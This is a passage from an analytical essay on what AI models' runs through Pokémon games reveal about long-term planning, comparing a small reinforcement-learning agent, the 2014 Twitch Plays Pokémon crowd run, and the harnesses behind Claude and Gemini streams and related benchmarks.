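Undirected persistence gets a player almost nowhere. To "fail upwards", a player needs at least a tendency to go somewhere new. Bradshaw quoted a friend's claim that random button presses had once finished the game, but later corrected it because the completed attempts had involved some human direction or cheating. Even the crowd that played Red in 2014 chose its moves far better than chance. When Pleines and colleagues removed the reward for reaching new places, their program reached no milestones and visited about 35 squares of the map, compared with more than 4,000 with the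 reward in place.

### Why failing an easy test can still be informative

Failing an easy test can be much stronger evidence about a model's planning than passing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good planner would finish Pokémon 95% of the time and a poor planner 60% of the time, because saved progress helps the poor planner. Finishing would then raise the odds that a model is a good planner by a factor of about 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60), while failing would lower them by a factor of 8 (0.40 / 0.05).

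This reasoning breaks down if models fail for other reasons. Suppose poor vision halves both chances, to 47.5% and 30%. A finish is still equally strong evidence, but a failure now lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3 (0.70 / 0.525). For much of 2025, critics ignored the role of vision in Claude's failures and so read too much into them.

Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots in 2026, and Gemini finished Blue with few aids. Once most strong models finish a game, completion no longer distinguishes them, and any remaining differences are in how quickly and sensibly they play.

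### A small network that finished the game

Two months before Gemini became the first language model to finish a Pokémon game, a much smaller system finished one. *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and &lt;10M Parameters* (2025) announced the result on the forum Hacker News in March. The developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives points for some of the results, and learns to repeat the actions that earn points. According to *RL Algorithm and Policy*, the network had about five million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. DeepSeek's language model has roughly a hundred thousand times as many. The network could remember at most about 1,000 steps, a small part of a game that takes tens of thousands.

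This seems to strongly support the view that Pokémon requires little planning. A network that can't read and forgets everything older than 1,000 steps can hardly have followed its own plan for the whole game. *Pokémon Battling* adds that half of the game's objectives involve winning fights, yet the developers didn't have to teach the network how to fight.

But the developers had put much of the plan into the system. They rewarded the program for reaching particular places and objectives, and a Hacker News reader complained that this "smuggles in" outside knowledge of the game. The network also received a list of completed story events from the game's memory. Scripts, fixed pieces of code that act for the player, taught and used the move Surf, solved the boulder puzzles, threw away surplus items and supplied unlimited money. The item and money scripts removed some of the dead ends. *Results*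 acknowledges that the developers did not yet have a run stable enough to prove that the system could win with every script turned off, though it had won with each one removed separately.

The training method also kept progress more thoroughly than the game does. According to *The Swarm*, many copies of the program played at once, and whenever one completed a required objective, all the others loaded its saved game and continued from there. If each copy had a 1% chance of passing an obstacle, at least one of 100 copies would pass it on the first try about 63% of the time. *Actually Coding the RL System* reports a peak speed of 10,000 steps a second and a seven-hour training run with scripts, which allows for up to 250 million button presses. Claude's second public run, by comparison, ended after 35,000 actions.

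The simpler programs of Pleines and colleagues had less help and covered at most about a fifth of the game. They earned points for story events, new places, healing and higher levels. Their play was also short-sighted. When a program could choose its own first Pokémon, it always took Charmander, which is weak against the first gym leader. Charmander was one button press closer than Squirtle, the best choice, and so earned the program its points sooner. The training method made future rewards worth 0.3% less for every step of delay, giving an effective horizon of about 333 steps (1 / (1 − 0.997)), while beating the gym leader took more than 3,000.

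The two projects differed in other ways too, but much of the gap between finishing a fifth of the game and finishing all of it probably came from the developers' knowledge of the route, which is the part of the plan the game doesn't supply. The small network shows that a player can finish Red without making long-term plans if someone else provides them. A general model on a stream gets no points and plays a single copy of the game, so it has to get the route from its own reasoning, guides it has read, or its harness.

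## What the crowd-played run of 2014 shows

Eleven years before the model streams began, viewers of the channel Twitch Plays Pokémon played a shared game of Pokémon Red by typing button names into the chat, and a program pressed those buttons. The crowd knew plenty about the route but had hardly any control over the character. It blundered constantly and still reached the Hall of Fame, so its run is a useful check on how much finishing the game can prove about a model.

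### One character, a million players

An anonymous Australian programmer started the stream on 12 February 2014. His program read the chat, picked out words such as "up", "a" and "start", and sent the matching key presses to an emulator. In Engadget's *Twitch Plays Pokemon, but can Twitch beat Pokemon?* (2014), he explains that the game suited this setup because it always waits for the player and because even a very poor player tends to make some progress.

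*The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (Aleta and Moreno, 2019) reports that by the third day nearly 10,000 people were playing at any one time. The game could perform only one action at a time, so a command that arrived while the character was moving had no effect. The video also reached viewers 20 to 30 seconds late, so they were typing commands for a place the character had already left.

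On the sixth day, after the crowd had spent almost 24 hours in the spinning-floor maze of the Rocket Hideout, the programmer changed his program to count the commands that arrived over a few seconds and carry out only the most popular one. Some players protested by typing "start9", which opened and closed the menu over and over. Within three minutes these messages went from four a minute to more than 300, and the game stalled for over eight minutes. The programmer restored the old rules, then about two hours later introduced a compromise that let players vote on which rules to use. In "anarchy" mode the game took every command as it came, and in "democracy" mode it carried out the winning command every five seconds. Democracy began when more than 75% of the players voting on the mode wanted it, and lasted until that share fell below 25%. The programmer later moved these thresholds to 80%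 and 50%.

The crowd beat the Champion on 1 March, after 16 days, 7 hours and 45 minutes according to Twitch's *TPP Victory! The Thundershock Heard Around the World* (2014). Guinness World Records' *Most users to input a command to play a live streamed videogame* lists 1,165,140 participants, but in one stretch of the game that Aleta and Moreno studied, 46% of the players sent only one or two commands.

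Twitch also claims more than 122 million commands, a figure that is almost certainly far too high. The same post uses it for all chat messages, and other counts of those are much lower. Haque (2019), in *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch*, collected 38 million data points from the stream. The researcher Alex Leavitt counted more than 50 million messages, according to Game Informer's *More People Watched Twitch Plays Pokemon Than Stanley Cup Finals* (2014).

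The best count of the commands alone comes from Kirwan's doctoral thesis, *An investigation into how distributed creative communities engage in the creative process* (2024), which uses the surviving chat logs. The logs begin on 14 February and contain about 12.8 million commands. Going by Kirwan's daily tables, about 4.2 million of these were votes for anarchy or democracy, which leaves roughly 8.6 million button commands. One viewer's tally during the run, 3.7 million presses by 20 February, is consistent with this.

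### Fifteen hours at a ledge

Aleta and Moreno wanted to know how a crowd without a leader makes progress. They used the stream's public chat logs and recordings, and first examined a small area that the crowd reached on the third day. The character has to walk to the right along a path beside a ledge. A single "down" command drops him over the edge, and he has to go back to the beginning of the path. One person can cross in under two minutes, but the crowd needed more than 15 hours. It got past the hard part once, after nearly seven hours of falling and starting over, but then lost a fight with a trainer on the other side and had to begin again.

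The researchers sorted the players into six groups by how many commands each had sent. The mix of buttons changed over time in nearly the same way in every group, from people who typed one or two commands and left to people who stayed for hours, so almost everyone seems to have understood what the character had to do.

To find out why the crossing took so long, Aleta and Moreno simulated the area with a delay of 25 seconds and 100 players sending commands at each step. Some players belonged to a "herd" that always sent the best command for the position on their screens. Others pressed buttons at random, and "griefers" pressed only "down" to annoy everyone else.

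When all 100 players belonged to the herd, the character never got out. Suppose he has to walk right and then turn upwards. Everyone types "right" until they see him reach the turn, but by then he has been walking past it for 25 seconds. They all type "left", again for 25 seconds too long, and the cycle repeats.

Players who press buttons at random break the cycle. When they made up 1% of the players, the crossing took almost 3,000 hours on average. The time fell steeply as their share grew and was shortest at around 40%. Even griefers helped when there was little other randomness. Aleta and Moreno conclude that players who departed from the crowd's behaviour made the crossing possible.

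This is well supported for the simulated crowd, but less so for the real one. The simulated crowd never allows for the delay, but some real players knew about it and tried to compensate. The logs for this stretch record only the minute of each message, so the researchers could not tell clever players from careless ones. They could estimate the number of griefers, because "down" was almost never useful there. Among the most active players, 7% pressed it unusually often, and 1% used it for more than half of their commands. Both shares are consistent with a 15-hour crossing, but so are many other mixtures of players.

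### What voting changed

Voting helped the crowd in a few places but had little effect on the rest of the run. Players finished the Rocket Hideout maze more than 40 hours after they arrived, because they struggled to switch to democracy, the voting mode, and stay in it.

Of the nearly 400,000 people who voted on the mode, 54% only ever chose democracy, 28% only ever chose anarchy, and the rest voted for both. Yet the crowd played most of the game under anarchy, because democracy needed more than a simple majority, and once its supporters had won it they stopped voting and started playing, so the anarchists soon took control back. At any time, fewer than 5% of the voters were switching from anarchy to democracy.

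The Safari Zone differed because it had a step limit and an entry fee. Game Developer's *Twitch Plays Pokemon and accidentally popularizes a new genre*, a blog post from the last days of the run, points out that the crowd might have run out of money there, with no way to earn enough for another attempt. The programmer thought the area was probably impossible with so many players. He told Hilliard (2014), in *An Interview With The Mind Behind Twitch Plays Pokémon*, that he had planned to remove the step limit with a cheat code, but democracy made this unnecessary. There, democracy's supporters learned to keep voting instead of playing, which kept them in control for longer, and the anarchists seem to have eventually accepted that they needed democracy.

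*Crowdsourcing Controller* (2022), which uses the run as an example of many people sharing one set of controls, describes the character as slower and more cautious under democracy but able to get past the hardest challenges. That fits the Safari Zone, where a few wrong presses could ruin an attempt. Nobody ran the same crowd without voting, so it is not certain that it would have failed. The programmer told Hilliard that he had not expected so many players to finish the game under the original rules, because parts of it need precise movement.

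### The crowd's mistakes and the models' mistakes

The crowd and the models both got stuck at small trees, for almost opposite reasons. According to Diplomatic Courier's *Anarchy vs Democracy*, the crowd took over four hours to cut down a tree on the way to a gym, a task that normally takes no more than 20 seconds. Players knew they had to cut the tree but could not enter the right button presses in the right order. Claude Opus 4.5 had no trouble with the buttons, but it spent days walking past the tree at Erika's gym.

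Conflicting and delayed commands caused most of the crowd's mistakes, while the models' mistakes came largely from misreading the screen and losing memories. On 23 February, players trying to fetch a newly caught Pokémon from storage accidentally released 12 others, including some of their strongest. They had also meant to get a Pokémon that could learn Surf, but picked the wrong item and got one that couldn't. In both cases the crowd had a sensible sub-goal but entered the wrong commands.

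Many players already knew the game well. Game Developer's post argues that this let them plan for difficulties a newcomer could not have foreseen. For instance, players worried that the crowd would waste the Master Ball, an item that never fails to catch a Pokémon, so they planned to use it for something worthwhile first. Models also know a good deal about the game from their training data, but they lack a way to recognise from the screen where they are in the story. A crowd of experienced players could usually do that at a glance.

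Each player knew only part of the crowd's plan, and they organised on other sites, mainly the forum Reddit, which Kirwan describes as a hub for discussion and organisation. On 19 February, while the crowd was in the Rocket Hideout, Reddit users posted 2,919 new threads about the run.

The plan was hard to lose because many players shared it. If one player misunderstood the situation, the others could carry on, and a newcomer could look at the screen and type something useful within seconds. A model playing on a stream starts afresh after each summary, much like a newcomer, but it depends on a single set of notes. When Claude's notes filled up with false statements in its first public run, there was no other player to correct them, and the run ended.

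The crowd also sometimes escaped from trouble because some people were always doing something unexpected, and in a maze or beside a ledge one unexpected press can be enough. A model that gets the same screen and the same notes is likely to choose the same action again, much like the simulated herd, although the herd looped because of the delay and a model loops because of what is in its context. The resemblance still suggests that models are sometimes stuck for a long time because they try too few different actions, rather than because they lack understanding. More variety would have done little for Opus 4.5 at Erika's gym, because it had to face one particular tree and choose Cut from a menu.

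In 2014 the spectators chose the moves, whereas viewers of the model streams have no say in them, and any outside help comes from the person who runs the harness. The crowd also had help from its programmer. When players managed to reset the game by pressing four buttons together, he happened to be watching, so he loaded a recent save and disabled the select button. Together with the change to the voting rules, this makes the crowd's run more like Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run, during which the harness changed, than its second. The similarity to the model runs is especially close in the Rocket Hideout, where the programmer introduced voting for the crowd and, more than ten years later, changes to Claude's harness made the same maze easier for Opus 4.5.

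### Days and steps

By the clock, the crowd was slightly faster than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Player | Game | Time to finish | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | Red | About 26 hours | No count |
| The crowd, 2014 | Red | About 392 hours | About 8.6 million button commands typed from 14 February on |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | 813 hours | About 106,500 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | 406.5 hours | About 36,800 actions |

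The hours of the two runs are not comparable. The crowd's game ran day and night with someone nearly always pressing a button, whereas Gemini's game waited while the model reasoned about its next action.

The inputs are even harder to compare. Most of the crowd's commands can't have reached the game. If each press took 24 game frames, as in the experiments by Pleines and colleagues, the game had time for at most about 3.5 million presses in 392 hours, well under half of what players typed. Each of Gemini's actions, though, could contain several presses. Even at ten presses per action, its second run would have used about 370,000, roughly a tenth of the crowd's maximum. Gemini probably played much more efficiently than the crowd, but the figures are too rough to give a ratio.

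The crowd was slow nearly everywhere, as one would expect, since it couldn't reliably walk in a straight line. Aleta and Moreno write that it took ten times as long as an average person and that its progress was remarkably fast apart from the places where it got stuck, but their own figures are inconsistent with both claims. The run lasted about 15 times the 26 hours they give for an average player. Without the 15 hours at the ledge and the 40 in the Rocket Hideout, it would still have lasted about 13 times as long.

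### What a finish proves

A simple model of the run predicts that the crowd should have failed. Chen (2014), in *A Crude Analysis of Twitch Plays Pokemon*, treats the game as a series of good and bad moves in which each bad move cancels a good one. A player's command is right with probability q. If another player's command arrives before anyone has seen the result of the first, the two clash and a right move becomes a wrong one. With N players who each type r commands a second and see the result after d seconds, the chance that a command helps is:

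Chance of a good move = q × e^(−r(N − 1)d)

As long as this is above one half, the players drift forwards and are certain to win eventually. Chen tries q = 0.99, one command every ten seconds (r = 0.1) and a delay of 0.15 seconds, about how long a person takes to react to something they see. With these values, 19 players finish about seven times as fast as one, but with more than 46 players a win is no longer certain.

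The real delay was far longer. With d = 25 seconds and only two players, the chance of a good move is 0.99 × e^(−2.5), or about 8%. The crowd won, even though this formula gives thousands of players almost no chance.

The model's assumption that mistakes cancel progress is roughly true beside a ledge, but not elsewhere. A second "right" in a corridor does no harm, a lost fight still leaves the team with its experience, and badges are permanent. The crowd's win is therefore real-world support for the argument that the game supplies part of the plan. It also shows that a player can finish without being able to carry out a short sequence of moves reliably. Finishing the game is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of how well a frontier model sticks to a sub-goal or how sensibly it recovers from mistakes.

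The crowd's buttons were badly timed but far from random, so the run does not show that a player needs no plan. At the ledge, the share of "right" commands rose and fell with the character's position, and players pressed "left" mostly when he had fallen and had to start over. A stream from August 2014 used input much closer to random, with buttons chosen by the position of a pet fish in its bowl. In the crowd, nearly everyone shared a goal, and thousands of people remembered the way.

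The crowd's run is therefore good evidence about a player with a sound plan and terrible control. The models of 2025 mostly had the reverse problem, and the crowd's success doesn't show that such a player will finish the game. Claude's second public run, for example, ended because it never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. The crowd might have needed hours to walk up to him and press "a", but many of its players would have known to do so.

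## How much of the planning the harness did

Nobody told Claude to talk to Bill, but Joel Zhang did help Gemini with a similar problem in the Rocket Hideout. The player has to talk to a guard there twice to get the key to the lift, and Zhang told the model so. He thought this was fair because the need for a second conversation was a bug that the game's makers fixed in a later version. Still, differences between the two runs partly reflect what the two engineers chose to tell their models.

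Critics point out that every streamed run measures the model and the engineer together, and that a badge count doesn't show how much each contributed. The problem is worst for claims about planning, because a harness can do some of the planning.

### The Claude and Gemini harnesses of April 2025

In April 2025, Google's staff publicized that Gemini had overtaken Claude. Gemini had got nearly twice as far in about 68,000 actions, compared with about 215,000 for Claude. Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* examines the software behind those figures. Both models received annotated screenshots, some game-state data, advice on how to play, a place to save notes and regular summaries of their history. The table shows where the harnesses differed.

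| Part | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen labels | A coordinate grid, with colours for squares the player can and can't enter | More detailed text labels |
| Text minimap | None | A map of the surrounding area, written as text |
| Pathfinding | A tool that walks to any valid square on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that plans routes, including to squares far off the screen |
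| Second-model critic | "Critic Claude" | "Guide Gemini" |
| Changes by the developer | Mostly before the stream and between runs | During the run |

Bradshaw thought the labels and the minimap gave Gemini a significant advantage, because neither model could read the screen well. According to *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, Gemini's harness had to copy the game's text from the emulator's memory, so Gemini didn't need to see the screen.

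He also thought Claude arguably had the better pathfinder, because its tool always reached the square Claude asked for. Gemini's helper had to work out the route by reasoning alone. Zhang instructed it to imitate a breadth-first search, which checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. Zhang added the helper on 14 April, and it got Gemini through the worst maze in the Rocket Hideout.

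A reader disagreed, pointing out that Claude's tool covered only the visible screen, so Claude still had to work out that it should go around a wall. Gemini's helper could cross half a map in one go, as long as Gemini had already explored the ground in between. The reader added that a model that spends all day in a maze may have forgotten its plan by the time it gets out. The reader's point matters more for planning than Bradshaw's because a tool that covers a longer route leaves the model fewer decisions and fewer chances to forget its goal.

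Zhang also edited Gemini's instructions as it played. When he noticed it inventing routes between floors, for example, he discouraged it from planning such routes. Hershey had tuned Claude's harness too, but mostly off camera. He told Engadget that he had spent "some ungodly number of hours tinkering" to get an early Claude model out of the house and to Professor Oak. Editing during the run let Zhang respond to whatever was holding Gemini up that day.

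Zhang explained on his description page, Gemini Plays Pokemon, why he warned viewers against such comparisons: "Gemini and Claude have different tools and receive different information". He thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings, and he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. When a Reddit user asked why Gemini had been so much more successful, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." He may have overrated his own work, but he had seen the effect of each change to the harness.

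Hershey said he had tried not to "hyper engineer" Claude's harness, and that it would be trivial to build a better program for beating the game with Claude as one part of it.

Direct help didn't always work either. In the Rocket Hideout, Zhang once told Gemini to stay on one floor and solve the maze there, but Gemini left anyway.

### Seeing, remembering and deciding

Some parts of a harness, such as screen labels, help the model see the game, and others, such as notes, help it remember. Only the few that help it decide what to do next, such as a critic or a tip about a guard, replace planning outright.

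*Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red* is the best account of what each kind of help did in 2025. An anonymous researcher tried the three models on Hershey's basic harness, made changes, and described what followed. These are one person's observations, without scores or repeated runs.

The models needed help with seeing. Without coloured squares, they kept trying to walk through walls. Even with them, they would mistake open ground for a building and walk up and down looking for its door. The harness also supplied the name of the current town from the game's memory. Without that, the models made up a location and acted on it, and one concluded that it must have teleported four cities away. A model that is wrong about which town it is in can't carry out even a good plan. Help with seeing therefore makes a run a cleaner test of planning, but it hides a weakness that matters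 for agentic capability as a whole.

A harness that helps a model see can also remove some of the planning the game normally requires. A reader of *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, a post about the run that Claude Opus 4.7 finished in May 2026, gave an example. Opus 4.7 had difficulty in Rock Tunnel, which is dark, so it left to get Flash, the move that lights it up. Human players normally want Flash there, but Opus 4.7 didn't need it because the harness already marked the squares it could walk on.

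To help the models remember, the anonymous researcher gave them a tool for permanently labelling places on the map. Claude then stopped forgetting where the healing centre was. But it used the tool only after firm coaching, and a wrong label could distract it for hundreds of actions.

The researcher also had the harness mark every square Claude had already visited if Claude went too long without progress. This made little difference at first. Claude used the marks better in Viridian Forest, an early maze, once the researcher supplied a plan for searching it. The instructions told Claude to do a "depth-first search", which means following one branch to its end before going back to try the next. Claude made a credible attempt but lost confidence just short of the exit.

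The critic was a second call to the model that gave the player hints when it seemed stuck. It sometimes repeated the player's false beliefs, but the researcher judged that it helped more than it hurt. When a hint works, the critic has done part of the revising, so that part should not count as the player's own planning. It may still count in the model's favour, since the critic was the same model, but the engineer decided when to call the critic and which kinds of failure it should look for.

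Pathfinders are a borderline case, because the model picks the destination and the tool picks the route. The researcher thought Claude's navigation tool hid a lot, since none of the three models could do anything harder than walk in a straight line.

Even giving different models the same harness is hard. Claude read the game's text best when it was split into several pieces, while Gemini needed it in one long piece placed before the screenshot. o3 often ignored information returned by a tool, so the researcher had to send it as a new message.

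### A player that only picks from a list

Jev, the decision model that TypeSafe AI launched on 15 September 2026, shows how much of the decision-making a harness can take over. It only picks from a list and produces no text, so it can't write plans or notes for itself.

Andrew Boyd announced his attempt on 17 September, according to TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5*, and his project page says Jev entered the Hall of Fame on 23 September. Claude Opus 5 coached Jev by rewriting the options. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the 474 entries in the list of changes describe a failure and the change that followed it. If all 474 fell within those six days, the harness changed about every 18 minutes on average.

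Jev made the choices but could work out little for itself, so Opus 5, Boyd and the viewers noticed problems and made revisions. Jev walked into the closed entrance to Lorelei's room 53 times, and it used one ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes. To slow down such loops, the harness began prompting Jev for a decision every six seconds instead of about once a second. Opus 5 also cut the text sent to Jev by about two-thirds and replaced numbers with words. Viewers typed tips into the chat, and the useful ones helped improve the list.

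Christian Mathiesen built a separate harness that reads the game's memory, lists the legal options and lets Jev pick one. It never writes to the memory, so it can't give the player items or skip a fight. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. On his project page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen has the game's professor explain that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". He shows the run live there and, unlike Boyd, doesn't claim that Jev finished the game.

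The professor's remark leads into an advertisement for Mathiesen's company, Frigade, whose assistant shows people the next step in a piece of software. Boyd's company, Standard Agents, sells a platform for building AI agents. Both developers therefore gain if people believe that the software around a model matters. But Mathiesen's failed first version also suggests that it matters, and he had no obvious reason to invent the failure.

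The Jev runs show that a harness can do nearly all the planning, but not that the 2025 harnesses did, because Gemini and Claude wrote their own commands and could ignore advice. One test would be to put a much weaker player into the same harness. If it still finished the game, the stronger player's finish would be little evidence of its planning ability. Nobody has published that test for Zhang's harness or Hershey's.

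*How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) measures what each part of a planning agent contributes in another game, where the agent has a fixed number of shots. The agent has four layers, which track its beliefs, plan, check the plan using fixed rules, and ask a language model to revise it. Most of the agent's competence came from the first three layers, and it called the language model only occasionally. The agent's design left the language model little to do, so these results can't be carried over to a stream where the model writes every command. They do show that researchers can measure how the work is divided between harness and model, which the people running the Pokémon streams never did.

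### One harness with several models, one model with several harnesses

To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, researchers need to compare several models in one harness and one model in several harnesses. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) does both. The project began as a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. In one half, programs fought Pokémon battles against each other. In the other, meant to test long-horizon planning, agents raced through the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, as far as the first gym leader.

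The organisers divided the route into 15 milestones. They ranked agents by the number of milestones reached, and ranked those that reached all 15 by completion time. Agents received images of the screen and a few facts about their team, such as levels and health, but no data on items, puzzles or moving obstacles. The game kept running while an agent reasoned, so slow reasoning added to its time.

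The organisers also described every harness by how it represented the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gave and any extra training of the model. Their own harness had a pathfinder, a tool for looking up knowledge, and helper agents that handled fights and gym puzzles, reflected on mistakes and checked whether an objective was complete. A central agent kept a route plan and called on the helpers. The harness therefore gave all three sorts of help, including a good deal with deciding.

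| Player | Set-up | Result, to the first gym leader |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner in the study | None | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | Small networks trained from scripts that a language model wrote | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | None | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| anthonys, the fastest entry with a language model in control | Language model with a pathfinder | 1 hour 29 minutes |
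| Gemini 3 Flash | Organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Organisers' harness | Between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes |
| Leading models of the time | No harness beyond the basic loop | Effectively 0% of the route |

Without a harness, the models wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. The organisers also tried Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, general programming harnesses from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agents did impressively at first, but over thousands of decisions they lost track and often had false beliefs about their progress. The same models succeeded in the organisers' harness.

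This is the best evidence for the objection, because the software changed while the model stayed the same. But the organisers built the harness that did well, and probably put more work into it than into setting up the alternatives. They also removed every aid at once to get the 0% figure, so the result doesn't show which kind of help mattered. A model that plans well but can't tell a door from a wall would also score close to zero.

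The gaps between models in the shared harness are also weak evidence about planning. Gemini 3 Flash, a model built for speed, finished sooner than the larger Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions, so part of its lead came from answering quickly. *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* gives better evidence that the model matters, because Zhang raced both models in his harness. He ran only one race, but reply speed can hardly explain why Gemini 3 Pro finished so far ahead.

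In an unusual division of work, Heatz had a language model break the route into sub-goals and write a script for each. The team then trained small networks to copy the scripts and improved the networks by trial and error. A language model did some of the planning, as in Boyd's run, but it never controlled the character. Any credit for planning should therefore go to the model that wrote the scripts, though its work isn't visible when the finished agent plays.

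An earlier test gave models almost no help. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton project unconnected with Joel Zhang's stream, tested models on ten games from the 1990s, including Pokémon Crystal. The models received the raw screen, a short description of the controls and the goal, and a place to keep notes. The rules forbade hints, labels on the screen and data from the game's memory. To check the interface, the researchers had a person complete the first levels of a few games with the same information.

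Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for the highest average score, 0.48% across ten games. Each reached the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, for 4.8%, and scored zero in the other nine. Only GPT-4o reached a checkpoint in Pokémon Crystal, scoring 0.9%. The best score rose to 1.6% on a smaller set of games that paused while the model was thinking. Thinking time can't explain the low scores in Crystal, because that game waits for the player.

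The same month, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in Joel Zhang's harness. The contrast exaggerates the effect of the harness, because the Princeton group gave each model one attempt per game and stopped runs that made too little progress, while Zhang's run lasted 813 hours.

Pokémon may depend on the harness more than other long tasks do. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a basic prompt and one tool are enough for most of the tasks that models can solve. Software that automatically improved the harness often helped less on Terminal-Bench than giving the model more computing time, but it brought clear gains on two benchmarks made of long games.

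An elaborate harness also tends to narrow the gap between strong and weak models. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and a weaker model on games and puzzles such as Minesweeper, chess and poker. Averaged over 11 of these tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 0.72 out of 1 with a baseline harness and 0.82 with the elaborate one, while the weaker model rose from 0.45 to 0.74. The gap shrank from about 0.26 to 0.08. With the elaborate harness, the weaker model processed nearly four times as much text, while Opus 4.7 processed 44% less. If Pokémon harnesses work the same way, finishing a game with an elaborate one reveals less about a model than finishing with a plain one, and the amount of text the model processed may reveal more than the result.

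### What happened when developers took the aids away

These objections apply much more to the 2025 runs than to the 2026 runs. After his elaborate harness drew criticism, Zhang ran Gemini with progressively weaker ones. According to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, around March 2026 Gemini finished Blue without the minimap, the data on which squares it could enter, or the helpers Zhang had prepared for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. The public evidence for this is thin and consists mainly of notes on the stream's own page. Gemini could still write Python programs to plan its routes.

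Whether those programs count as help depends on who wrote them. A pathfinder that Zhang supplies does some of the model's work. If Gemini notices that it keeps getting lost and writes its own, it has set itself a sub-goal, which is arguably better planning than navigating without a pathfinder. In 2025, The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* gave the model some credit for choosing when to use helpers that Zhang had built.

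milkkarten (2026), in *Continual Harness*, a forum post by one of the researchers behind a paper of the same name, describes the same shift. On Zhang's stream a person edited the harness early on, but by the time Gemini played Crystal the model was doing it. It named its own strategies, wrote tables to work out puzzles and turned tricks into tools it could use again. The post concludes that playing a long game is "a harness problem, not a model-scale problem". That goes too far, given how differently two models did in the same harness on Crystal, and a harness that the model improves for itself depends on the model being good enough to do so.

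By May 2026 Hershey had also removed the critic, the hints for understanding the graphics, much of the general advice, and limits on notes and button presses that had protected Claude from its own mistakes. He had added two tools. One let Claude zoom in on part of the screen, probably because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 hadn't recognized the floor switches in Victory Road. Opus 4.7 saw the switches without it. The other tool stored screenshots. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 mistook the healing centre for a shop because of its blue roof, and later used a saved picture to correct itself. According to the post, this tool probably wasn't decisive. Because Hershey both added and removed aids, the run doesn't show that the harness got weaker overall, but he did remove the part that most directly replaced planning.

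The strongest result for the defenders came a month later, when Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed with what Anthropic called a "minimal, vision-only harness". The best models of 2025 had scored under 1% on VideoGameBench with roughly the same set-up, though on different games. Anthropic has not published its harness.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that even a minimal harness can matter. It reports a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which it says Fable 5 had fallen short. Strands makes software for building agents, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

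Newer scores from other researchers cover only the opening of the game. All the models in *SpeedrunBench* used OpenCode, a general programming harness similar to the ones that had failed on Emerald, and three of them reached the first badge in Blue. The two games differ, but this suggests that strong models no longer need a harness built for Pokémon to get that far.

The benchmark also includes a test in which a model edits a complete recording of its button presses instead of playing live. The model needs no vision for this and doesn't have to remember its earlier inputs, because they are all in the recording. When models were given Opus 5's successful run and 200 rounds to improve it, their runs all still took nearly four times as long as the human record, about the same as the original. Help with vision and memory did not produce a better route here. However, one wrong edit can ruin everything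 after it, so the test may understate how well the models plan.

### Whether memory tools are a fair part of the agent

Some defenders go further and argue that a few of the aids should never have counted against the models. A language model could not play for more than a few hours without summaries or notes, and people routinely give models these tools for long jobs. According to milkkarten's post, programming agents like Claude Code work because of the instructions, memory and helper agents around the model. Testing a model without any memory would therefore measure a setup that nobody uses.

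The anonymous researcher held a similar view, that a fair harness makes up for things the model clearly isn't built for, such as long-term memory and reading pixel graphics, but leaves the reasoning and most of the decisions to the model. The researcher still wondered whether it was fair to tell a model to label every doorway it passed through.

Bradshaw set a stricter standard, writing that for Pokémon to be a good benchmark, models would have to manage mostly on their own, without specialized tools. A blank notebook meets that standard because it would work just as well for a model doing someone's accounts, but a minimap drawn from the game's memory or a helper prepared for boulder puzzles does not. Hu's harness gave Fable 5 little more than a blank notebook and screenshots.

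A notebook also leaves the planning to the model, which has to decide what to write down and keep. According to a reader who followed the Claude stream, Opus 4.6 once noted what the floor switches in Victory Road looked like. The note helped with later boulder puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying up its memory.

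## How much was remembered and not worked out

Even with a harness as bare as Hu's, a model can still draw on what it learned about the game in training, which no developer can remove. People have been writing guides to Pokémon Red and its remakes since the 1990s, and language models learn from such text. Critics therefore object that a model that seems to plan ahead may only be recalling someone else's plan. If they are right, finishing the game is poor evidence that the model could work out how to complete an unfamiliar task.

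The objection applies mostly to how a model chooses sub-goals, since a walkthrough is largely an ordered list of them, such as delivering a parcel, beating a gym leader, or fetching the key for a door. It applies less to how well a model holds on to sub-goals or revises them.

### What the models recalled on the streams

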